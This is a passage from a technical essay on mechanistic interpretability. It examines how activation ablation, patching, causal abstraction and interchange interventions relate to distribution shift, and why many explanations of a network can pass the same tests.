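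However, replacing an activation with a natural value can do more damage than replacing it with the mean. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated 12 blocks of an image classifier, using 50,000 images. Replacing a block's output with its output on another image did more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none. This is partly because the natural replacement moves the activation about √2 times as far. If outputs have variance σ², their squared distance from the mean is σ² on average, while the squared distance between two independent outputs is 2σ² on average.

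They also shuffled each mean ablation, so that the change had the same size but no relation to what the block had computed. The shuffled and real ablations reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount, differing by less than 0.02 percentage points on average. Ablating one block in this network therefore mostly measures how sensitive the network is to any disturbance there. In another image classifier, some real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled counterparts, so the comparison can detect a difference when there is one.

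### Right answers through unused pathways

The result of an edit outside the support is still correct for that edit, but it may not describe how the network ordinarily works.

An example from Grant and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. A network decides by the sign of

y = h1 − h2 + h3/2 + h4/2

and h1 always equals h2, so the two cancel and the decision depends on h3 and h4. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. If an investigator copies h2 from the second run into the first, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1. The patch has transferred the second run's decision, apparently confirming that h2 carries it, but in ordinary runs h2 never tips the balance. Grant and colleagues consider such perfect cancellation unlikely in practice. They give a second example in which a unit that is silent on every natural input switches on after the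 edit and supplies the expected answer.

They call such shifts pernicious and others harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights multiply the added part by zero. Whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim being made. In a simulated task, they trained the alignment search to keep swapped activations close to natural ones, which reduced the earth mover's distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Across 30 training runs, this distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in how well the learned directions worked on a different set of classes.

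Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that an edit's distance from the natural activations does not identify whether it misleads. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an edit. They switched the pathways off and repeated the edits to find which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them. Among the interventions that had produced the expected answer, they then checked whether those that needed a planted pathway lay further from the natural activations.

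Liu and Chen scored this with a measure that is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are", the scores never exceeded 0.62. Activity in later layers was a better guide. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This scored 0.82 or more when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. The two-bit example has the same structure, since a = 1 and b = 0 are each ordinary values and only the pair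 is new.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 per cent for one task, but only when the search was barred from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. These figures could be too low, because the test often misses unnatural combinations.

Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their edits move the activations, and some now do. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged language models, reports changes of 1.5 to 3.6 per cent of the activation's length in an early layer and 5.3 to 14.3 per cent in a late one. The changes never exceeded 0.6 of the natural spread between prompts. These figures help researchers judge how much the experiment disturbed the model but, given Liu and Chen's results, can't show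 that an edit worked through the usual mechanism.

### Moving the input instead of the neuron

In November 2026, *The Tangled Web They Weave* proposed a way to suppress neurons without leaving the states that a network can reach. Instead of setting the neurons to zero, the investigator changes the input until they fall to zero by themselves. At each step, a matrix J records how the chosen neurons respond to small changes in the input. The investigator specifies a direction u that lowers all the active ones at the same rate, and moves the input by

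v = J⁺u

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. This is the smallest movement of the input that has the desired effect, or comes closest to it. The unchanged network then computes everything else, so every state along the way belongs to some input.

In the copy network, changing the input to set an activation gives the right answer for b. Starting from (1, 1), lowering x2 to 0 also lowers b to 0, and the output stays at 1. Now add a third unit c that copies x1 and affects nothing. Setting c to 0 directly leaves the output at 1, but lowering x1 until c reaches 0 also lowers a, so the output falls to 0. This makes c appear to affect the output, although x1 caused both changes. Editing c alone avoids this confounding.

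The paper reports such links in a hand-built network that sorts points in a plane into quadrants. The strongest links there run in both directions between first-layer neurons and the later neuron they feed, even though a later neuron cannot affect an earlier one in such a network. The links make sense as a record of which neurons rise and fall together, which suits the paper's aim of finding groups of neurons that jointly represent a feature. The paper describes the method in terms of Pearl's abduction, action and prediction, but Pearl's action step keeps the exogenous input fixed, so changing the input gives a result for a different unit.

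So far, the evidence comes from very small networks with two-dimensional inputs. The path can get stuck where neurons switch on or off, even if a suitable input exists elsewhere, and the results depend on the choice of inputs. Text is also a problem because a prompt can't move continuously from one word to another. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers a compromise. It fits a curved surface to the natural activations and moves the activation along that surface, so the input stays fixed and the edit stays close to activations that occur naturally.

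### Averages over inputs and edits

Each rerun gives an exact result, but researchers usually want an average over more inputs and edits than they can run. Asiaee proposes certified interventional fidelity, a method that puts error bounds on these averages. The researcher declares an input distribution D and an edit distribution Π, and gives each run a score from 0 to 1. The target θ is the average score over all inputs from D and edits from Π.

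If the investigator fixes the number of runs n in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is 0.043. The guarantee fails if the investigator keeps looking at the results and stops when they are favourable. To allow for that, Asiaee replaces δ at run n with 6δ/(π²n²). These amounts add up to δ over all n, so the bounds hold at every moment simultaneously, but after 1,000 runs they are 0.095 wide on either side.

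A second construction is usually much tighter. It imagines a gambler betting against each possible value of θ. If that value is correct, the gambler's expected gain is zero, and the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 5 per cent. The method therefore rejects a value once the gambler betting against it has made that twentyfold gain. When scores vary little, the method rejects wrong values quickly, which reduced the number of runs in Asiaee's experiments by a factor of 10 to 30. Investigators may also concentrate on edits that seem likely to fail, as long as they keep drawing some from Π and weight the results to compensate.

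Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. He swapped activations between pairs of images in both networks and counted how often the networks' predictions agreed. When each retained unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, they agreed 99 per cent of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, agreement fell to 69 per cent. Every swapped value came from a real image, but the higher swap rate mixed the images more thoroughly. The drop fits the thesis that the ordering tracks distribution shift, though Asiaee did not measure how far the mixtures were from natural activations.

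The method certifies a claim only for the declared D and Π, and it does not establish whether D resembles real use. Asiaee states that the method deals with estimation, not with whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure. Another explanation might get an equally good certificate.

### Edits inside the support and observations outside it

Edits can give a different answer from recordings even when they stay within the support, so the thesis is wrong as stated. In the earlier example where x1 and x2 match 90 per cent of the time, all four combinations of a and b occur, so setting b to 1 creates no new state. Recording and editing still give different answers because the edit changes how often each state occurs.

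One could defend the thesis by counting changes in frequency as distribution shift. Since a and b form a complete layer, the recordings contain the output for each state, and an investigator only has to weight those outputs by the new frequencies. But working out those frequencies requires knowing that an edit to b does not change a. If the network computed a from b, the same edit would set both to 1, and the output would always be 1. "Distribution shift" covers both cases, and an investigator needs the causal model to know which shift the edit produces. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the thesis, because it brings back the distinction between seeing and doing that the thesis was meant to replace.

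Evidence from language models also suggests that the size of a shift is a poor predictor of its effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) edited activations at two neighbouring positions in the text given to a Gemma 3 model. The edits moved the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed. The study concludes from the activations' direction and length that the edits stayed within the natural range. Those two measures could miss an unnatural combination, but the difference in effect between the positions doesn't depend on them.

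Ablation can also reveal something that was already happening in ordinary runs. Ahmad and colleagues studied components that seem to compensate when researchers ablate another component, as in the Google DeepMind study. Many of them had already been counteracting the ablated component, and removing it only ended that effect. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out that other components switch on only after an ablation.

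Distribution shift can undermine both observational and interventional claims. Observational claims can fail without any intervention. If x1 and x2 always match, b predicts the copy network's output perfectly, but on new inputs where they vary independently, b does no better than guessing. Joshi and colleagues cite a similar problem with interventional evidence, in which ablating a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test data but the circuit proves brittle on other data.

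| | On states that occur in the inputs under study | On other states |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Testing a probe on similar text | Testing a probe on a new kind of text |
| Editing | Patching that produces a familiar combination | Zero ablation far outside the usual range |

The thesis also doesn't distinguish the upper two rungs, since a rerun passes through the same state whether it answers a question about one case or counts towards an average. Whether an edit leaves the support depends on what the investigator includes in the state. Setting b to 0 on the input (1, 1) stays within the support if the investigator records only b, but leaves it if the investigator records a and b together.

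## The choice of variables as what the ordering tracks

People usually explain a network in broad terms, such as saying that it recognised a threat or added two numbers, and each such description covers many different settings of the activations. A second account of the ladder attributes the differences between its rungs to this choice of variables. On this account, the differences disappear for individual activations, because an investigator can record and set every one of them. They return when someone describes the network with fewer, broader variables, because the omitted detail can still affect the output, as a hidden cause would.

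### The sum of two activations

Suppose an investigator describes the hidden layer of the two-bit network by the sum S = a + b, and the inputs occur with these probabilities:

| a | b | S | Share of inputs | Copy network: Y = a | XOR network: Y = a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |

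In the copy network, the recordings give

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8

To intervene on S, the investigator has to set a and b to values that add up to 1, which means either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With each of them used in half of the runs,

P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

On the input (1, 1), S is 2 and the output is 1. The counterfactual question of what the output would have been if S had been 1 has the same two answers as the earlier question about a and b disagreeing. Switching off b gives 1, and switching off a gives 0.

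The figure of 0.5 depends as much on the investigator's choice of edits as on the network. If a share q of the edits use (1, 0), the result is q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. One natural choice is to copy the pair (a, b) from a randomly chosen run in which S was 1. Then q is 0.8, and the intervention agrees with the recordings. This agreement holds for any summary of a complete layer, because the procedure reproduces the mixture of states in the recordings. But on the input (1, 0), where S is already 1, setting S to 1 this way changes the output in a fifth of the runs, whereas setting a single activation to the value it already has never changes anything.

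This trouble does not arise in the XOR network, where the output is 1 when S is 1 and 0 otherwise, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same output. The recorded probability, the effect of the edit and the counterfactual for the input (1, 1) all equal 1, whatever q is. In both networks the sum discards which of the two units is on, but only the copy network's output depends on it.

The omitted detail in the copy network is only partly like a hidden cause. It affects the output when S is 1, and the input determines both the detail and S, much as natural resistance influenced both treatment and survival in the hospital. But the counterfactuals differ. The patient who died either had the resistance or did not, so the doctor's question had an answer even if nobody could find it out. On the input (1, 1), both units are on, and even a complete record of the run doesn't determine which of them would have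 been off, so the question is incomplete until somebody specifies the edit.

A single activation also leaves out detail, since b does not specify a. But do(b = 1) has a definite meaning, because it leaves a at whatever value the run gave it. In the earlier example, b therefore produced a gap only between seeing and doing (0.9 against 0.5), while every counterfactual about it had one answer. The first half of the thesis is thus too strong, since the lower two rungs do not always coincide even for individual activations. Using the sum also creates problems on the upper two rungs.

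### Ambiguous interventions

The problem is older than interpretability research. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous if the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In their invented figures, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 per cent have high LDL.

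| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Among people whose total cholesterol happens to be medium, the risk is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61. A diet that brings the total to medium through HDL gives a risk of 0.1, while one that does so through LDL gives a risk of 0.8. The average risk in the population is 0.48, so the same intervention on total cholesterol can lower or raise the risk.

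*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes trials in which researchers assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues argue that no consistent causal model has total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, because two diets with the same effect on total cholesterol have opposite effects on heart disease.

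Spirtes and Scheines discuss how to answer someone who asks for the effect of a medium total. The answer could be the whole range (0.1 or 0.8), an estimate that puts probabilities on the underlying values, or "can't tell". A single figure is misleading, but a randomised trial produces one, and its results give no sign that the figure depends on the choice of diet. An interpretability researcher who always raises a model's "honesty" by adding the same steering vector is in a similar position. The effect may be perfectly repeatable, but it is the effect of that vector, and another vector that scores equally high on honesty might have a different effect.

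In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines set the risk of heart disease at 0.3 for both kinds of medium total. Intervening on the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous. Similarly, the sum S determines the XOR network's output, but if some later unit copied a, the effect of do(S = 1) on that unit would depend on how the investigator carried out the intervention. So whether intervening on a summary variable has a definite effect depends on the outcome being considered.

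One remedy is to make the method of intervening part of the model. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to specify how each high-level intervention is carried out at the lower level. If doctors only prescribe diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, total cholesterol predicts the diets' results fairly well, but the error grows as the range of diets widens.

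Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, propose a general rule for choosing the mixture. In their example, two insurance companies offer three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The chance that a claim succeeds is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2. Customers of the first company who have a cheap plan have plan 1 in 80 per cent of cases, while at the second company the figure is 20 per cent. Under the rule, "give everyone a cheap plan" means giving each company's customers plans 1 and 2 in that company's usual proportions. The chance of a successful claim is then

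0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. If the two cheap plans are merged, the company still matters after the kind of plan is known, so the causal graph needs a new arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim represent the lost detail as an additional exogenous variable, which expresses the thesis about hidden causes mathematically. Summarizing a neural network's layers has the same effect. In the copy network, the pair (a, b) is a complete layer, so the input affects the output only through that pair. This is not true of their sum S, because x1 still determines the output among runs with S = 1.

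The rule weights the possible settings by how often they occur given the variable's causes. This works well for averages, but it cannot complete a counterfactual about one run of a network. If the high-level model includes the whole input as a variable, the cause of S on the input (1, 1) is that input, which never produces S = 1, so the weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both zero divided by zero.

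### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers often claim that a network carries out some simple algorithm, whose variables summarise the activations. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it for a detailed model L, here the network, and a simpler model H, the algorithm. An *alignment* between them consists of

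- a set of activations for each variable in H, with no activation in more than one set and any left over ignored;
- for each variable in H, a map π from settings of its activations to values of the variable.

The maps translate a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Call this translation τ. They also translate an edit i of the aligned activations into an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. H is a *constructive abstraction* of L if

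τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

for every edit i that the alignment covers. In other words, it must not matter whether one edits the network and then translates the result, or translates the edit and then runs the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Replacing a and b with S uses the last two. Merging a and b into a single variable with four values loses no information. The ambiguity comes from then merging the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the definition allows only if they have the same effects on the rest of the algorithm.

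Merging values can also improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. For the same reason, "S was 1" explains the XOR network's output better than "a was 1 and b was 0".

Researchers test a proposed alignment with *interchange interventions*, which are activation patches paired with predictions from the algorithm:

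1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input.
2. Run both on a source input, and record the algorithm's variable and the network's aligned activations.
3. Run both on the base input again, with the recorded values in place of the usual ones.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

A Stanford AI Lab blog post illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to the partial sum. On the base input 1 + 3 + 5, the hypothesized algorithm has a partial sum of 4 and a total of 9. On the source input 4 + 5 + 6, the partial sum is 9 and the total is 15. Putting the source run's partial sum into the base run changes the algorithm's total to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, copying the activation that supposedly holds the partial sum from the source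 run into the base run. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis. The output would stay at 9 if the activation had no effect, and it would be 15 if the activation held the final total.

A single match could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The share of tests in which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A network can give the right answer to every ordinary input and still score badly on this measure, because it may solve the task in a different way.

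Geiger and colleagues' maps assign a meaning to a setting of the activations only if some input produces it. The meaning is the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same setting but give the variable different values, the abstraction fails. Settings that no input produces have no meaning, so the algorithm makes no prediction about them. A talk on the method, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, identifies this as the crucial difference from steering.

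An ambiguous variable can easily score high on the accuracy measure. Suppose the hypothesis is that the copy network computes S and outputs 1 if S is at least 1. Each interchange replaces both a and b, so the prediction is wrong only when the source input is (0, 1). Accuracy is 98 per cent with source inputs drawn from the distribution above, and 75 per cent with all four inputs equally common. Errors occur only when S is 1 in the source input, and among those interchanges accuracy is 80 per cent under the first distribution and 50 per cent under the second. The 98 per cent score is high mostly because S is rarely 1 under the first distribution.

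An abstraction can sometimes merge values safely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of bits and decides whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. For the first pair, two hidden units compute r(x1 − x2) and r(x2 − x1), where r is the ReLU function. If the bits are equal, both units are 0. If they differ, the units are (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which bit is 1. The high-level value "different" therefore has two realisations, just as S = 1 does. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so the realisations have identical effects on everything that follows.

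Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger version by hand, with three shapes as possible inputs, and checked every interchange. The 81 inputs give 81³ = 531,441 tests in which the two relations come from two different source inputs, and the network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. In a network trained on the same task, according to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers found no sets of units that fitted the algorithm, but they did find a good fit after rotating the layer's coordinates so that each variable corresponded to directions in the layer instead of particular units.

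### Algorithms that are right on some inputs

An abstraction can pass every test on the inputs under study and still describe the wrong mechanism. The blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of a model with two inputs that always have the same value. Only the first affects the output, but an algorithm in which the second determines the output also counts as a valid abstraction. That algorithm makes wrong predictions on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

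Whether this can happen in the copy network depends on which activations the alignment includes. Suppose again that the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that under the algorithm the output equals b. If the aligned set contains only b, a single interchange refutes the algorithm, just as editing b alone did before. If the aligned set contains both a and b, and π returns the value of b, every interchange replaces both units, so the output always matches the algorithm's prediction. Because a and b are equal on both inputs, exchanging the whole pair cannot distinguish the value of a from the value of b.

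The algorithm gives the right output every time as long as the inputs remain restricted, but the post argues that this does not make it correct, because people study mechanisms to predict what happens on new inputs. In the comments, one reader noted that for any finite set of inputs, another model behaves identically on all of them and differently on the next one, so every method needs some assumption about inputs. According to the reply, this is true, but the algorithm misdescribes the mechanism even on the original inputs. Another reader suggested that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, in this case "x1 = x2". The reply was that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one.

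Stating the condition seems to be the minimum we should ask of an explanation, since many useful explanations hold only for typical inputs. But the post is right that stating the condition does not repair the explanation. Swapping a and b separately would repair it, and this takes a single run in this small network.

The same mistake occurs in trained networks, where it can be useful. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model GPT-2 to evaluate the formula (o1 AND o2) OR o3, in which each part is true half of the time. They then looked for places in the network that might hold the final answer. At one place in layer 7, interchanges agreed with the prediction about 78 per cent of the time, which is hard to call either a success or a failure.

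To find out where the interpretation worked, they drew a graph with a point for every input and a line between two inputs if interchanges succeeded in both directions. They then searched for large groups with lines between at least 98 per cent of the pairs. In one group, "o1 AND o2" was false, so the formula reduced to o3. The network held only o3 at this place, but on these inputs o3 equals the final answer. A place that held exactly o3 would score 81 per cent over all pairs of inputs, close to the measured 78 per cent.

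This is the blog post's puzzle in a trained network, except that here the error showed up on inputs outside the group. Li and colleagues added "o1 AND o2" as a separate variable, repeated the procedure and recovered the whole formula. They also showed that the network did not use (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which gives the same answer for every input.

They also applied the method to larger models. They gave Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then a question about one of them. The hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the statement's position held well for the first three statements and the last, but not for the six in between. With Llama 3.1, they tested a part of the activations that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent among English-speaking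 cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. The 98 per cent figures are weaker evidence than they look, because exchanging the language of two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so activations that have no influence on the answer would also pass the test.

Restricting the inputs can make almost any hypothesis look good. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reported the largest set of inputs on which each abstraction held, based on a million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) lets the algorithm change with the input and makes the trade-off explicit by measuring both how accurate the explanation is and how many inputs it covers. For the remaining inputs, it uses a model with no internal variables, which is trivially accurate because it includes no hypothesis about the mechanism.

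### Can a better choice of variables remove the problem?

Defenders of causal abstraction can object that the problem comes from a badly chosen variable rather than from the ladder. Nobody who understood the copy network would describe it by the sum of a and b. If a good abstraction never merges settings with different effects, interventions on its variables are never ambiguous.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds a high-level variable by putting two detailed settings in the same class if each outcome is equally likely whichever of the two is set. Each class is one value of the variable. To set the variable to a given value, one may choose any setting in that class, since the choice doesn't change the probability of any outcome. In the copy network's layer, with the output as the outcome, this procedure groups (1, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 1) with (0, 0), so the resulting variable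 is a. In the XOR network, it groups (1, 0) with (0, 1) and (0, 0) with (1, 1), so it merges even more settings than the sum does.

Xia and Bareinboim call this requirement the abstract invariance condition, and note that in most applications people assume it without being able to check it. With a neural network, researchers can check it by rerunning the same input with different realisations of the same value, so the objection is stronger here than in medicine. Where the condition holds, questions about interventions and counterfactuals on the larger variables have definite answers, and the upper two rungs merge again for a known input.

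But the condition is very strict for a language model, which gives a probability to each of many thousands of tokens. Two different settings of a layer will hardly ever have exactly the same effect on all of them, so the classes would contain about one setting each and summarise nothing. Researchers can require less, for example that the settings in a class agree on whether the model refuses a request. This gives them a good variable for predicting refusals, but it may still be ambiguous about what the model writes when it complies. The maps also need some restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if π can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm fits every network that solves the task.

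An imperfect variable can also be worth keeping. Suppose that a network for comparing pairs treats one mismatched pair as a match. The variable "the pair matches" does not fit the network perfectly, while "the pair matches or is that particular pair" does. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the first variable may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair. We could never say this if we always redefined variables to fit the network.

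Concepts such as honesty come from human purposes, and the different realisations of such a concept in a network may not all have the same effects. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) expresses doubt that any consistency condition, however weak, suits the large-scale variables of everyday causal talk, because the effects of changing these variables depend so much on how they are changed. An investigator can at least try several realisations of a concept on the same input and report how much the results differ.

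Even with perfect variables, the lower two rungs can give different answers, because correlated inputs can confound the variables as they confounded b. In the network that compares pairs, let B1 and B2 be 1 if the first and second pairs match, respectively. The output is then 1 when B1 = B2. If each variable is 1 on half of the inputs and they agree on 90 per cent of them, the output is 1 in 90 per cent of the recorded runs with B1 = 1, but in only half of the runs when an investigator sets B1 to 1. This difference remains whichever realisation of B1 is chosen, even though every intervention here is unambiguous and the counterfactual for each input has one answer.

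## Explanations that pass all three kinds of test and still disagree

A researcher with complete access to a network can check a proposed explanation against recordings, the average effects of edits, and edited reruns of a single input. If the rungs of the ladder rank explanations as well as evidence, each further kind of test should rule out some explanations, and complete access might eventually leave only one.

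The XOR network shows some of this narrowing. Its output is r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1), and the two r terms can count as separate units, c = r(a + b) and d = r(a + b − 1).

| a | b | c | d | Output c − 2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The value of c might already be the final answer, with 1 meaning yes and both 0 and 2 meaning no, so that the last step only outputs it. Or c might hold "a OR b", with 1 and 2 both meaning true, while d holds "a AND b" and the output is 1 when c is true and d is false. Both readings fit every recording, but they predict different results when c is copied from one run into another. If any output of at least 0.5 counts as 1, the OR reading correctly predicts the results for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, while the final-answer reading is wrong on 5 of them. For example, copying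 c = 2 from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) gives an output of 2, where the final-answer reading predicts 0.

A third description, that c and d *together* hold the final answer, is also consistent with the edits, because swapping the pair always transfers the source's answer. This description is coarser than the OR reading but does not conflict with it, so the two explanations left after the edits can both be true. Trained networks are much less tidy than this example.

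### 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR from two slightly noisy bits. They searched it for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search deleted parts of the network, ran what was left on its own, and kept the 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly on the validation data. It then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate whose values matched the neuron's activations, given the labels of the neurons feeding it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

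In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula and looked for neurons that might carry its intermediate steps. They found 56 formulas for XOR within the depth they allowed, and tested two of them by hand: "A or B, but not both", and "A without B, or B without A". For each, they tried all sets of neurons and all ways of translating activations into truth values, and scored them with interchange interventions. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including at least one for each formula.

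The experiment shows that a perfect interventional score can leave open both which formula the network uses and where in the network it computes it. The 159 placements all passed the interchange test, but they come from only two formulas. The 45,543 labellings had to match outputs and recorded activations, and nobody ran the interchange test on them. The difference between the two totals therefore doesn't measure how many explanations an intervention removes.

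As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search, excluding networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. In a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

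Some of the explanations that pass all three kinds of test differ only trivially. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that anyone can turn one valid circuit into another by adding a variable that does nothing, or by changing the coordinates in which a component's values are written. Overdetermination also produces multiple passing explanations, because when two neurons are redundant, a circuit containing either one will pass. Neither trivial changes nor overdetermination obviously accounts for finding two different formulas in one network.

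The problem seems to extend beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of it in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same output. The small difference between their outputs doesn't change the answer if the model scores that answer well above the alternatives.

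*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is in slight tension with the proof, in which a comfortable margin allows alternatives, but the proof concerns all the connections in a model, while the experiment concerns only a small group of neurons. Zero ablation and replacement with values from other inputs also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

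Different networks can also produce the same behaviour with different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The smallest set of units that carried the running answer in more than 90 per cent of interchange tests contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

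### Alignment maps that make any algorithm fit

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in sets of whole neurons. But networks often spread a variable over a layer, so most researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible transformation of the layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap one of the new coordinates between two runs, transform back to ordinary activations and run the rest of the network.

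The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it if the map can be any function, has five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it;
- the network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
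- the network solves the task.

The second condition means that a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can assign each input the values that the algorithm's variables should have. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the map can translate such a combination into any activations. By the third condition, some activations lead to the output that the algorithm predicts, so the map can be defined to produce those. The algorithm then passes the test perfectly even if nothing in the network resembles it, because the map has supplied the missing steps.

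This proves that a map exists, though it may be impossible to find. The experiments suggest that finding one is often practical. On the task of comparing two pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm well in early layers but much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network made the comparison. A flexible non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer. The same kind of map scored above 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

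A second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Among Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only those with 160 million or more learned to do this. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, because its last condition excludes them.

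However, the accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not used to train the map. Testing on held-out names would therefore have caught this illusion. This is a good check, but it depends on guessing which kind of new input the map will fail on.

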